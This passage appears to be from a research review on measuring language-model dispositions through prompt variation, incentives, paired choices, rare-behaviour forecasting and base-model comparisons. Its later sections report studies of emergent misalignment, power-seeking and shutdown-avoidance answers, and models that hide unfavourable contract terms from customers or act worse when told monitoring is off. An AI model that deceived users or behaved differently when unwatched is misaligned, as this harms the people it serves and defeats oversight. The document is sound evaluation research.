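| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 | 0.273 |
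| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 | 0.469 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 | 0.296 |

The unadjusted token probabilities were less accurate than a guess that gives every option the same share, which would be 0.363 away from the true distribution. Adjusting the temperature fixed most of the problem in the two OpenAI models but did little for Llama. The improvement in the OpenAI models suggests that their logits still ranked the less common answers sensibly. The strings also did better than the table suggests, because even 30 random draws from the true distribution would be 0.115 away from it by chance.

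Answers generated in a single list aren't independent samples. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for ten lists of 20 answers and found nearly the same order each time, with a rank correlation of at least 0.96. For a fair coin, the model tended to alternate heads and tails. When they asked for a list of one, it returned to its most common answer. The model appears to arrange a list to get the proportions right, which makes the list another way of describing those proportions. An evaluator who treated one list of 20 as 20 samples would calculate a margin of error that is far too narrow.

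*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison between models and people to newer models and other kinds of behaviour, using nine tasks from economic games and a personality survey. It used the Wasserstein distance, which also counts how far apart two answers are on a scale, so a guess of 60 is closer to 50 than a guess of 90 is. In a game where a player splits money with a stranger, all nine closed models were the same distance from the human players (25.8 on a scale of 100, to one decimal place). That would happen if all nine proposed the same split every time.

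Most general-purpose models did better when they described the distribution than when their individual answers were pooled. In the single-round games, Claude Opus 5's average distance was 26.7 when Huang and colleagues pooled its answers and 8.9 when it described the distribution of players' choices. It did better with pooled answers on two of the nine tasks. On one of those, predicting a survey answer, each prompt included the person's 49 other answers, so much of the variety came from the prompts.

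Centaur-70B, which was fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments, reversed the order on all nine tasks, with pooled answers giving the smaller distance. In the single-round games, the distance was 16.9 with pooled answers and 32.3 with descriptions. Huang and colleagues report the same tendency in the other models tuned on behavioural data, but the evidence is mixed, since pooled answers gave the smaller distance on only three to five of the nine tasks for each model. Centaur's training rewarded predicting what one person would do next, which is close to what a base model learns, so it's not surprising that its individual answers vary like people's. The fine-tuning may also have weakened its general abilities, since it scored 38% on a set of economics questions, while Llama-3.3-70B scored 66%.

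### Whose leaning a description measures

A verbalized distribution can be accurate without measuring the model's own disposition. In these studies, the researchers prompt the model to estimate how the public, or some part of it, would answer. A vegetarian can correctly estimate that most people eat meat, and a model that refuses every request of a certain kind could likewise estimate how many people would agree to help. Since the researchers score the distributions against human data, a better score shows better knowledge of those humans.

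One of Jang and colleagues' results fits this reading. Across the 100 poll questions, the error in GPT-4o's descriptions was almost unrelated to the error in its pooled answers (correlation 0.008). If both methods measured the same underlying leaning, they should tend to go wrong on the same questions, although the collapse onto single answers might hide a weak link.

Some evidence points the other way. When Jang and colleagues varied the wording of the questions, the distance between Qwen3-8B's pooled answers and the distribution the same model had described fell from 0.51 to 0.29. The pooled answers ended up closer to that description than to an even split (0.36), so the rewording brought out roughly the answers the model had described. However, the model was playing other people throughout. The result therefore suggests that its knowledge of the public shapes how it plays them, but doesn't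 show that a description reveals what the model would do when it answers as itself.

An evaluator could instead ask the model to estimate its own probabilities, but sampling can't confirm the estimate when the behaviour almost never varies. Even a wrong estimate may be a useful hint that a different wording could change the answer, for example if a model estimates that it would comply 20% of the time but refuses in all 300 samples.

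### Varying the wording and order

If the answer to each prompt is nearly fixed, an evaluator can get a graded result by varying the prompt and counting how many versions produce each answer. Jang and colleagues did this with four orders for the options, three phrasings of the question and three positions for the persona, choosing a combination at random for each call. The average entropy rose from 0.145 to 0.562 nats, and the distance from the public's answers fell from 0.46 to 0.36. Changing only spaces, punctuation and an opening phrase raised the entropy by 0.003 nats.

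The variation carried some information about real differences in opinion. The gaps between the Democratic and Republican personas had a correlation with the gaps in the real polls of 0.57 with fixed wording and 0.68 with varied wording.

What such a count measures becomes clearer with a simple model. Suppose a model's margin for an answer averages $g$ nats over all the wordings, and that changes of wording move it up and down with a standard deviation of $s$. If each reply shows only which side of zero the margin is on, the share of wordings that produce the answer is

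$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{g}{s}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An average margin of 3 nats with a spread of 3 gives 84%, and so does an average of 12 with a spread of 12. An average of 12 with a spread of 3 gives 99.997%. The count therefore measures the margin in units of the model's own sensitivity to wording. This has an advantage over raw nats, since multiplying all the logits by the same number changes $g$ and $s$ equally and leaves the share alone. But the result depends on the wordings the evaluator chooses, because bolder rewordings make $s$ larger.

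Varying the order of the options can also make position bias look like indecision, as it did in Qwen3-4B's choices between earlier and later payments. On poll questions with two options, varying the prompts increased the distance between Qwen2.5-7B's answers and the public's from 0.15 to 0.22. Evaluators should therefore break the results down by order before treating a mixed result as a weak preference.

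### Varying the incentive

Another approach is to offer the model a growing reason to choose the other answer and record where it switches. With the red and blue pots from the first section, for example, the evaluator can put $100 in the red pot and raise the amount in the blue pot until a model biased towards red chooses blue. If the model's answers are nearly deterministic and it switches only once, repeatedly halving the range between $101 and $200 finds the switching point to the nearest dollar in about seven questions.

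Near the switching point the model's answers usually vary, and sampling there gives more information. The figures below are invented.

| Extra money in the blue pot | Blue chosen | Log-odds of blue (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| $16 | 12% | −2 |
| $18 | 27% | −1 |
| $20 | 50% | 0 |
| $22 | 73% | 1 |
| $24 | 88% | 2 |

The log-odds of picking blue rise by half a nat per dollar. If the same linear trend continues down to $1, the model favours red by 9.5 nats when the blue pot holds only $1 more, and would pick blue about once in 13,000 replies. A few hundred samples near $20 can therefore give an estimate that would otherwise take tens of thousands of samples at $1. This estimate depends on the trend staying linear, which the data near $20 do not test.

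The switching point is more reliable than the extrapolated margin. Like the share of wordings, it doesn't depend on the overall scale of the logits, so evaluators can compare it across models without access to the logits. But a model that switches at $20 could do so because it strongly prefers red or because it gives little weight to money.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues fit a curve of this general kind, but they vary the questions and the system prompt instead of offering rising payments. They place each model's propensity on a scale, with a value $\theta$ usually between −3 and 3. For each question, GPT-4.1 followed a written rubric to estimate the lower and upper limits, $b_l$ and $b_u$, of the propensities that would still allow a correct answer. The chance of a correct answer is then

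$$P = A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big)$$

where $a$ sets how sharply the curve falls at the limits and $A$ scales the peak to 1. The curve has a hump because either extreme can cause mistakes. Someone too averse to risk turns down good bets, and someone too fond of it accepts bad ones.

For example, with the paper's standard settings, the formula gives a model whose bias towards red is 1.5 a 16% chance of correctly answering a question with a tolerated range of −3 to 0.5, and an 84% chance if the range is −3 to 2.5. A test whose questions have many different limits can therefore place the model on the scale even if the model answers each question the same way every time.

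The researchers wrote about 250 questions for each of four propensities: colour preference, attitude to risk, introversion, and willingness to answer beyond one's knowledge. They tested 12 models without a system prompt and with seven system prompts that requested biases ranging from one extreme to the other. In 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity, the correlation between the requested and measured bias was at least 0.90. GPT-4o followed the prompts less closely on introversion (0.60), and a Nemotron model hardly followed them (0.12). With no system prompt, Llama 3.2 was strongly risk-seeking (−2.79).

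The method can still saturate. When a system prompt told OpenAI's o1 to be extremely cautious about answering, its estimated propensity was −13.68, with an uncertainty of 393. Its answers had probably stopped changing with the questions' limits, which left many values of $\theta$ fitting about equally well.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also tested whether propensities help predict which questions a model will get right on six existing benchmarks. Adding the propensity limits to a list of each question's other demands made no clear difference when the predictor had trained on questions from the same benchmarks. On benchmarks it hadn't seen, adding them slightly improved predictions for 10 of 12 models. The average gain was 0.019 on a score where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect prediction gets 1. This supports the descriptions of the questions more directly than the values of $\theta$.

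### Allowing a neutral answer

A question with only two permitted answers can make a model with no preference appear to have one. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) studied how much this matters in 24 models in *Mind the Gap*. They asked each model which of two values, such as truthfulness and privacy, it prioritizes, and ranked 16 values by the answers. They then ranked the same values by the model's choices in 3,000 dilemmas. In some runs the model had to choose one of the two options, and in others it could also answer "equal preference" or "depends".

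When the models could decline to choose between abstract values, they did so at least 48% of the time, and some always did. Two models can therefore give the same answer when forced to choose, even if only one of them would still give it when allowed to decline.

The neutral option also changed how well the two rankings agreed. For Llama-3.1-405B, the rank correlation was about 0.2 when both sets of questions forced a choice. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could be neutral about the abstract values but still had to choose in the dilemmas. Mahajan and colleagues argue that the option filtered out weak preferences, leaving the ones that guide behaviour. When models could be neutral in the dilemmas too, the correlation dropped to around zero or below for many models.

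That drop is weak evidence about the models' values, because the researchers discarded neutral answers before ranking. If a model is neutral in 95% of 3,000 dilemmas, only 150 decisions remain to rank 16 values, and they come from an unusual set of dilemmas. The question format can also change a conclusion about models in general. Agreement between the rankings rose with a model's overall capability in the mixed format (a correlation of 0.58 over 16 models) but not when every question forced a choice (−0.2).

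A neutral option measures the strength of a preference better if the evaluator keeps the neutral answers. Suppose two models both choose truthfulness over creativity in every forced comparison. If, when they can answer "depends", one still chooses truthfulness in 90% of wordings and the other in only 10%, the first model's preference is more robust. However, developers may train a model to avoid taking sides, and a model that always answers "depends" gives the evaluator no more information than one that always answers "truthfulness".

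### Building a scale from paired choices

Paired comparisons can measure a large preference through a series of smaller ones. Under the Bradley–Terry assumption used in reward models, the margin between two options is the difference between their scores. If a model picks A over B 88% of the time and B over C 88% of the time, each margin is 2 nats, so the margin between A and C is 4 nats. Six such steps would measure a 12-nat preference, using samples in which the less preferred option comes up one time in eight. The evaluator has to find options close enough for the answers to vary, and all the choices have to fit a single scale.

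Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, gave seven open-weight models every pair within four sets of 50 items: jokes, people a runaway car might hit, US cities to compare by population, and isotopes to compare by half-life. They used four prompts, both orders and repeated samples for each pair.

If a model's choices come from a single scale plus random noise, and it usually picks A over B and B over C, it should pick A over C at least as often as it makes the more consistent of those two choices. In nearly all the tests, the models broke this rule more than noise could explain. For example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. The violations remained when Chawla and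 colleagues looked at one prompt and one order at a time.

They propose that a model switches between several internally consistent rankings. Three rankings are enough to produce circular preferences. If a model uses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B equally often, it picks A over B two thirds of the time, and does the same for B over C and C over A. Their statistical model estimates up to five sets of scores and a weight for how often each set applies, and it allows for random answers. They then convert the weights into an effective number of rankings, $e^H$, where $H$ is the entropy of the weights.

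On the car dilemmas, that number was 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B, 1.93 for Gemma 3 12B, 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B and 2.57 for human answers. The main human ranking accounted for 59% of choices and favored protecting children and pregnant women. Another accounted for 26% and favored protecting doctors and executives at their expense, so an average of the two rankings would describe neither. On pairs that Chawla and colleagues left out of the fitting, several rankings usually predicted answers as well as or better than one, with the largest gains on the car dilemmas and half-lives.

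The extra rankings aren't necessarily different sets of values. OLMo 3 7B had an effective 4.86 rankings of cities by population, although only one ranking is correct. DeepSeek-R1 placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one, which looks like confusion about Denver. The highest counts are also doubtful because the fit allowed at most five rankings, and in tests on artificial data it was less reliable when the data contained five. Some of the rankings may reflect the prompt or the order of the options, since the fitted model has no separate terms for either. These results are a reason for a disposition test that adds up margins along a chain to check a few of the long comparisons directly.

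### Extrapolating to rare behaviour

These designs help little if the behaviour almost never appears under any wording the evaluator has tried. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such behaviour from the prompts that come closest to producing it. They estimate the probability that a reply to each prompt shows the behaviour, then look at how the highest of these probabilities rises as the number of prompts grows.

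Their method relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Let $Q(n)$ be the probability that only one prompt in $n$ reaches. They assume that for large $n$

$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

where $C$ and $k$ are constants that they fit to the ten highest-risk prompts in the evaluation. In this invented example, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts halves $-\ln Q$:

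| Prompts | −ln Q | Probability for the riskiest prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 14% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 37% |

An evaluator who tried 1,000 prompts would have seen at most a 1.8% chance of the behaviour on any one of them. The last two rows show the forecast.

In one test, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities. They asked it two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. They used 100 to 1,000 of the system prompts to forecast the highest probability of the misaligned answer among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The average error was 0.05 overall, but 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no system prompt in the evaluation had pushed that probability above 50%. A simpler method, which fits a curve to all the prompts instead of the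 riskiest ten, had an error of 0.18 in those cases.

Forecasts of much smaller probabilities were less precise. For the probability that a model would write one specific harmful text, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true maximum. Forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

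Most of these results used token probabilities. In a smaller test with samples alone, Jones and colleagues drew at least 100 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 prompts that tried to get past its refusals. Their predictions of the highest probability were off by 0.17 on average, and three times out of four they correctly predicted whether it would exceed 50%. The test took at least a million replies, and the researchers suggest avoiding most of this sampling by dropping prompts that soon look unlikely to be among the riskiest.

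Low entropy limits this method too. With 100 replies per prompt, a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 replies will almost always give a count of zero, and the fit needs about ten prompts with counts above zero. When the researchers had fewer, they raised the number of replies to 500 per prompt. If a model's margin is 12 nats on every prompt in the evaluation, even 500 replies per prompt will give too few nonzero counts to extrapolate from.

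The forecast also assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the evaluation prompts and that the power law holds beyond the range tested, which was at most a thousandfold. A developer can make the first assumption more plausible by sampling evaluation prompts from real traffic, but that assumption fails when attackers adapt their prompts to the model's refusals.

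## Comparing a chat model with its base model

When a chat model gives one answer 300 times out of 300, its base model often gives several. Developers of open-weight models frequently release both, so an evaluator can ask the base model the same question and look for leanings that the chat model's answers no longer show. When Jang and colleagues blended base and chat weights in different proportions, the answers became less varied as the share of chat weights increased. This doesn't by itself show that the base model is an uncensored version of the chat model. A base model only continues text, so its varied answers could reflect leanings that survive in the chat model, the many kinds of people who might have written the next line, or a failure to process the question correctly.

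### Questions for a model that only continues text

A base model given only a question may continue with another question, as if the text were an exam paper, or with a reply like one on a web forum. The evaluator therefore writes an unfinished document in which the answer is the obvious next part.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) did this with 4,174 scenarios, each offering one aligned and one misaligned action. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can either follow its developers' specification or secretly make the successor loyal to itself. The prompt tells the model that it is an AI, sets out the scenario and the two options, and ends with "Answer: (", so that the natural next token is a letter. The researchers averaged the results over eight prompts per question, combining four layouts with both orders of the options. Some layouts made the models favour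 whichever option came first, but with most prompts the first option received between 40% and 60% of the probability.

They also trained their models on a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions, so the format was familiar. An evaluator working with someone else's base model can't do that, but can put a few worked examples in the prompt. These examples may skew the answers, as the dummy "Answer: C" did with Llama 2.

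Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, use sentence completions instead of answer letters. They wrote 240 sentence openings in eight categories, such as deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. One is "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The model completes each sentence three times at temperature 1, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scores every completion from 0 to 10 for alignment. Base and chat models can both complete sentences, so they can receive identical prompts.

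However, the two models may treat the same prompt differently. A chat model may complete the sentence as itself or treat it as a writing exercise, while in a base model's completion "I" could be anyone. The scores are also somewhat rough. When GPT-4.1-mini scored 100 of the same completions, its agreement with Claude was moderate (0.63, where 1 is perfect).

### Misaligned choices before and after post-training

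Tice and colleagues tested whether text about AI influences how models behave. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the text about AI systems. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. For others, they added synthetic articles and stories in which AIs chose the misaligned or the aligned action, either throughout training (about 1% of the text) or only in a final billion tokens. All the models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

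The table gives the share of misaligned choices. Of the chat models' system prompts, "You are an AI assistant" is the closest match to the base prompt. The system prompt in the last column also asks for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Base model | Chat model, "AI assistant" | Chat model, "helpful, honest, and harmless" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7% | 41.0% | 33.5% |
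| Mostly removed | 30.9% | 31.4% | 27.7% |
| Misaligned AIs added throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% | 20.9% |
| Misaligned AIs added at the end | 73.5% | 47.5% | 42.6% |
| Aligned AIs added throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% | 9.3% |
| Aligned AIs added at the end | 0.9% | 14.4% | 9.4% |

For the model trained on ordinary web text, the rate was 4 or 11 points lower after post-training, depending on the system prompt. The prompts for base and chat models also used different layouts, so even the 4-point drop may not come entirely from post-training.

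The base models' rates are a rough guide to the chat models' rates. The two models trained on text about aligned AIs had the lowest rates before and after post-training, and the one trained on text about misaligned AIs at the end had the highest. But the model trained on text about misaligned AIs throughout started 6 points above the ordinary model and finished 14 points below it, so an evaluator with only the base models would have ranked these two in the wrong order. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training, though they have no firm explanation.

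Post-training also raised the rate in both models trained on text about aligned AIs. The researchers attribute this to a mismatch between the safety data, which mostly covered toxic content and dangerous requests, and their questions, which covered deception and power-seeking.

The synthetic documents covered the same scenarios as these questions, so some of the effect might be memorisation. On 1,503 other questions with no matching documents, training on documents about aligned AIs throughout still cut the base model's rate from 40% to 6%, but training on documents about misaligned AIs throughout made no difference. Each row of the table comes from a single training run, so small gaps between rows may be due to chance.

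### High entropy and informative answers

A rate of 44.7% is less alarming than it looks, because picking letters at random would give 50%. Changing the training text changed the rate substantially, so these questions can detect a leaning when there is one. But the ordinary model's rate alone can't show whether the model had competing leanings or barely understood the scenario. On personality questions, removing text about AI from the training data moved a base model's answers closer to random. The researchers attributed this to a poor grasp of how an AI system should behave, so the model's higher entropy probably came from having less information.

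Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) found an extreme version of this problem in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*. They put 25 multiple-choice questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey to 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and recorded the probability of each answer letter. They divided the entropy of each answer distribution by its maximum possible value, so 1 means an even split between the options.

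The entropy of people's answers varies a great deal from question to question. People split almost evenly when asked their sex, but nearly everyone answers "no" when asked whether they gave birth in the past 12 months. Each base model's answers had similar entropy on both questions, and that entropy depended much more on the model's size than on the question.

The option letters were largely responsible. Every model was substantially biased toward "A", especially models with a few billion parameters or fewer. The order of the options on the question about sex could therefore make GPT-2 appear to represent a population with far too many women or far too few. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged the probabilities over different orders of the options, the base models' entropy was close to 1 on every question, regardless of model size.

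As with Qwen3-4B's choices between payments, an even split after averaging doesn't mean the model was undecided at any one prompt. The survey study also averaged probabilities instead of margins, which can hide a small leaning, though a large one would still have shown. For example, if a base model favours the letter A by 2.2 nats and the answer "yes" by 0.3, averaging the probabilities over both orders puts "yes" at 53%, while averaging the margins puts it at 57%.

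Post-trained models were about as biased toward answering "A" as base models were. But after averaging over the order of the answer options, their entropy varied much more from question to question, so the content of the questions seems to have affected them more. The lower-entropy answers were more informative here, but they still didn't describe Americans accurately. GPT-4's answers came closest to the census, yet on 19 of the 25 questions they were nearer to an even split than to the census figures.

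Near-even answers also distort comparisons with human groups, because they look most like the answers of whichever group is most divided. Santurkar and colleagues gave opinion surveys to early OpenAI models and others, and the base models seemed closest to people who were lower-income, moderate, and Protestant or Catholic. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that these groups' answers were the closest to uniform.

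A simple precaution is to include questions that almost anyone would answer the same way. If a base model splits evenly on whether a randomly chosen person gave birth last year, its even split on whether an AI should resist shutdown is poor evidence of mixed feelings about it.

### Two readings of the base model's leanings

Suppose the base model passes that check and still chooses a misaligned action a third of the time, while the chat model almost never does. Researchers disagree about how to explain the difference.

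Post-training may hide a tendency without removing it, so that it can resurface later. Emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a chat model on a narrow bad habit makes it behave badly in general, supports this view. In the best-known experiment, GPT-4o gave toxic answers to unrelated questions after being fine-tuned to write code with security holes. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) attributes this to the erosion of safety training rather than to new learning. If that is right, the base model's tendencies predict which behaviors will return as the safety training erodes.

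On the other reading, post-training picks out a character. Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic develop this idea in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). To predict text well, a base model has to imitate many kinds of speaker, real and fictional, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. The base model's answer is then an average over everyone who might be speaking:

$$p(a) = \sum_s p(s)\, p(a \mid s)$$

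where $s$ is a speaker and $a$ an answer. In an invented example, a base model gives 60% weight to a careful assistant who chooses the misaligned action 2% of the time, 30% to a film villain who chooses it 90% of the time, and 10% to a joker who chooses it half the time. The overall rate is 33%, which describes none of them. If post-training raises the assistant's weight to 98% and leaves 1.5% for the villain and 0.5% for the joker, the rate falls below 4%, although no speaker's tendencies have changed.

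The assistant character may retain some of the base model's dispositions. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes the assistant as a patchwork of fragments from many speakers, which inherits whatever values those fragments contain.

The two readings lead to different predictions:

| Further training | If post-training covers old tendencies | If post-training selects a character |
|---|---|---|
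| Harmless data, chat model | Old tendencies start to return | Little change |
| Bad behaviour with an innocent explanation, chat model | About as much harm as without the explanation | Much less harm |
| Narrow bad behaviour, base model | Little change, as there is no cover to wear away | Broad change towards a worse character |
| Narrow bad behaviour, chat model built on a well-behaved base | Little to uncover | Possible harm, since the base has also read about bad characters |

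### Testing the readings

Training on insecure code causes much less misalignment when the examples give an innocent reason for writing it. The original insecure-code experiment produced no broad misalignment when the training examples presented the same flawed code as educational. Marks and colleagues discuss a related method, inoculation prompting, in which the user asks for insecure code in each training example, so writing it shows obedience rather than malice. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a case in which this method cut misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to 3%, though targeted prompts could still bring much of it back. Erosion alone can't easily explain why the same code does less damage when the request changes.

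*Story Imprinting* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Its fine-tuning data consisted only of third-person stories about human characters, which contain no direct evidence about how an assistant behaves, yet the characters' traits could transfer to the Assistant.

The evidence from base models is more mixed. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, and separately on secure code as a control, with two random seeds each. On their ten-point alignment scale, the insecure version of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base scored lower than the secure version by 1.34 points with one seed, which was not statistically significant, and by a significant 2.29 points with the other. Qwen3-30B-Base also had a significant drop with only one seed (1.00 point). So narrow training can sometimes misalign a base model that has no safety training to lose, as the character reading predicts.

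The alignment score of DeepSeek-V3.1's chat version fell by 3.06 and 4.42 points with the two seeds, on average about twice as far as its base model's. Across the models, those that started out better aligned tended to fall further (a correlation of −0.60 between starting score and drop). Schreiber and Goldstein take this as a sign of erosion, but caution that it may only reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning. The correlation could also arise because a model that starts at 9 out of 10 has more room to fall than one that starts at 5. Only two of the 12 open models, both with over 200 billion parameters, became misaligned with both seeds, so the comparison between base and chat versions rests on very few cases.

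A well-behaved base model doesn't seem to protect much against emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues tested whether pretraining on text about aligned AIs could prevent it and report negative results. This is a problem for the reading that later training covers up the base model's dispositions, since those base models rarely chose misaligned actions and should have had little misalignment to uncover.

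Evidence from inside the models does not clearly favour either the character reading or the covering reading. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., 2026) compared a model's internal activity before and after harmful fine-tuning and found several features that correspond to misaligned characters. A "toxic persona" feature controlled the misbehaviour most strongly. Training GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance or mathematics produced broad misalignment for any one of these subjects, and subtly wrong advice did slightly more damage than obviously wrong advice. A few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore good behaviour. This recovery could mean that the examples reselected the Assistant, as the character reading suggests, or that the safety training was still there to recover, as the covering reading suggests.

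*Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that classifiers detected emotional content in base models' internal activity as accurately as in tuned models', and presents this as support for persona selection. But both readings predict this result, because under both, post-training reuses what the base model already has.

These results favour the character reading for broad misalignment. But the readings overlap more than they appear to in the debate, because the other speakers remain when one is selected. The villain with 1.5% of the weight is, in practice, a covered tendency. Marks and colleagues are unsure how completely their model explains an assistant's behaviour.

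The choice of interpretation matters most for how an evaluator uses the base model's rate. If the rate is an average over speakers, it can show which behaviours are available to the chat model, but not how readily the chat model would produce them. Changing the speaker named in the prompt would help to separate the rates for individual speakers. In a similar experiment, Tice and colleagues trained a model on stories about a virtuous invented being and then told the model that it was that being. It made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary model did when acting as an AI. However, they had also removed most text about AI from its training data, which by itself lowers the rate of misaligned choices.

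### Further training as a probe

Fine-tuning a chat model can move a saturated answer far enough to measure, but it can create a tendency as well as reveal one. In the insecure-code experiments, for example, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task with one seed and all of it with the other by step 8 of 40, before any significant misalignment appeared. The result of such a probe therefore depends on how long the training lasts.

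*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) offers a careful way to measure the effects of fine-tuning. The main model, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers, and the comparison model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, has no separate reasoning phase. Kaplan fine-tuned both on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful. Kaplan then asked the models 30 questions, each in six wordings, about whether they would take more resources or power than a task needed. Other questions tested whether the models accepted human oversight and refused harmful requests.

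Kaplan compares each harmful fine-tune with one trained on correct answers to the same medical questions, rather than with the original chat model. Subtracting one result from the other removes the effects that fine-tuning has regardless of its content. Every model also answered every question twice, to show how much two measurements of the same model can differ. On self-interest, the two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 points, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero for 2 of 40 models, the number expected by chance.

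The table shows how much less often Qwen gave aligned answers about self-interest than the correct-advice version did, and how often Qwen gave harmful advice on new medical questions.

| Harmful share of training | Fall, reasoning on (points) | Fall, reasoning off (points) | Harmful advice, reasoning on | Harmful advice, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 | 0% | 25% |
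| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 | 2% | 42% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 | 4% | 51% |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 | 7% | 54% |

An evaluator who tested the 75% model with reasoning on would have found almost nothing wrong. Kaplan estimates that any fall on self-interest in that setting was no more than about 3 points. Switching off reasoning doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't have created the 30-point fall.

A ceiling effect explains some of the contrast. With reasoning on, the correct-advice model gave the aligned answer 96.6% of the time, and a judge gave 97% of its replies the top score on a seven-point scale. We can use log-odds to estimate roughly how large a drop the ceiling could hide. With reasoning off, the aligned share fell from 87.8% to 57.4%, a shift of about 1.7 nats in log-odds. The same shift from 96.6% would leave 84%, a drop of 12 points, which Kaplan's test would easily have detected.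 The observed drop was about a tenth of that, so reasoning did more than raise the scores to near the top of the scale.

In a separate run, only 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the 75% model's fall from 21 points to 5, even though the limit usually cut the reasoning short. Replacing the reasoning with 256 tokens of dots or a repeated stock sentence also seemed to reduce the fall, but by less, and the evidence for this effect was weaker. One of Kaplan's explanations is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so fine-tuning mainly changed how the model answers directly. If so, the model has one disposition when it answers directly and another when it reasons first, and neither is more real than the other.

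The versions trained on correct medical advice also show the effect of harmless training. Compared with the original models, Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests was 19 points lower, and Qwen's with reasoning off was 31 points lower. Neither model became detectably more self-interested, although the test could have missed a change of up to about 11 points in Llama. Refusals therefore looked like a superficial behavior that almost any training weakens, while self-interest changed detectably only when the training content was harmful. Kaplan did not plan the refusal comparison in advance and used only 35 requests, but the result suggests that the same interpretation need not fit every disposition.

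The same control matters for measurements of a model's internal activity. Training Qwen on correct advice shifted its internal "power-seeking" reading without making its answers less aligned. This shift was about twice as large as the further shift caused by harmful content. Without the matched model trained on correct advice for comparison, it would have looked like a hidden change for the worse.

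### Changing what a model believes about the test

A model may also behave well because it infers that it may be monitored. Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Propensities Please*, use further training to change that inference while trying to leave the model's tendencies unchanged. They test the model with and without a notice in the prompt that monitoring is off. The model may treat this notice as false, so they fine-tune it on about a thousand synthetic documents that present such notices as reliable, then test it again. They measure the gap between the rates of misaligned actions with and without the notice. A general rise in misaligned behaviour would raise both rates, so it would largely cancel out of the gap.

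In one test, Kimi K2.6 played a sales assistant and could hide unfavourable contract terms from a customer. With the notice, it hid them in 11% of conversations before the training and 90% after. Without the notice, the rate rose from 3% to 14%, so the gap between the two conditions widened from 8 percentage points to 76. But the researchers had instructed Kimi to pursue sales secretly. They had searched 13 open models for any that hide a goal without being told to, and found none.

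A version of GPT OSS 120B provides a better test of revealing against creating, because Redwood Research had trained it to seek reward and the tendency was in its weights. The prompt described the reward and the monitoring but did not tell the model to pursue a hidden goal. Haroen and colleagues compared several kinds of training:

| Model | Further training | Misaligned actions with the notice |
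|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking version | None | 9% |
| Reward-seeking version | Documents on unrelated AI infrastructure | 16% |
| Reward-seeking version | Documents supporting the notice | 33% |
| Original GPT OSS 120B | Documents supporting the notice | Under 1% |

The last row is the most persuasive, because if the documents themselves taught misbehaviour, the original model should have misbehaved too. The unrelated documents test whether any training of this kind makes the model more likely to misbehave. They account for 7 of the 24 points, which fits the researchers' conclusion that most of the effect comes from the specific documents. But the 95% interval for that 16% runs from 8% to 28%, so the unrelated documents' share could be much larger.

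They also checked whether the model had become more misaligned in general. On two other tests, one of honesty and one involving blackmail, its rates of misaligned action fell from 44% to 32% and from 36% to zero. The researchers suspect that the training damaged the model. A version trained with extra safeguards against such damage kept its blackmail rate at 35%, which suggests that the documents hadn't made it more misaligned. They also read the model's reasoning to see how often it believed the notice and still chose to be honest. That share fell from 39% to 34%, which could be chance. None of these checks can rule out a new tendency that appears only when the notice is present.

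Damage to reasoning was a wider problem. On alignment tests, the standard form of this training often made a model's reasoning much shorter or removed it, but scores on ability tests barely changed. Repeatedly pulling the model back towards its original probabilities between training steps largely fixed this. An evaluator who checked only ability scores could have missed that the trained model no longer represented the one under study.

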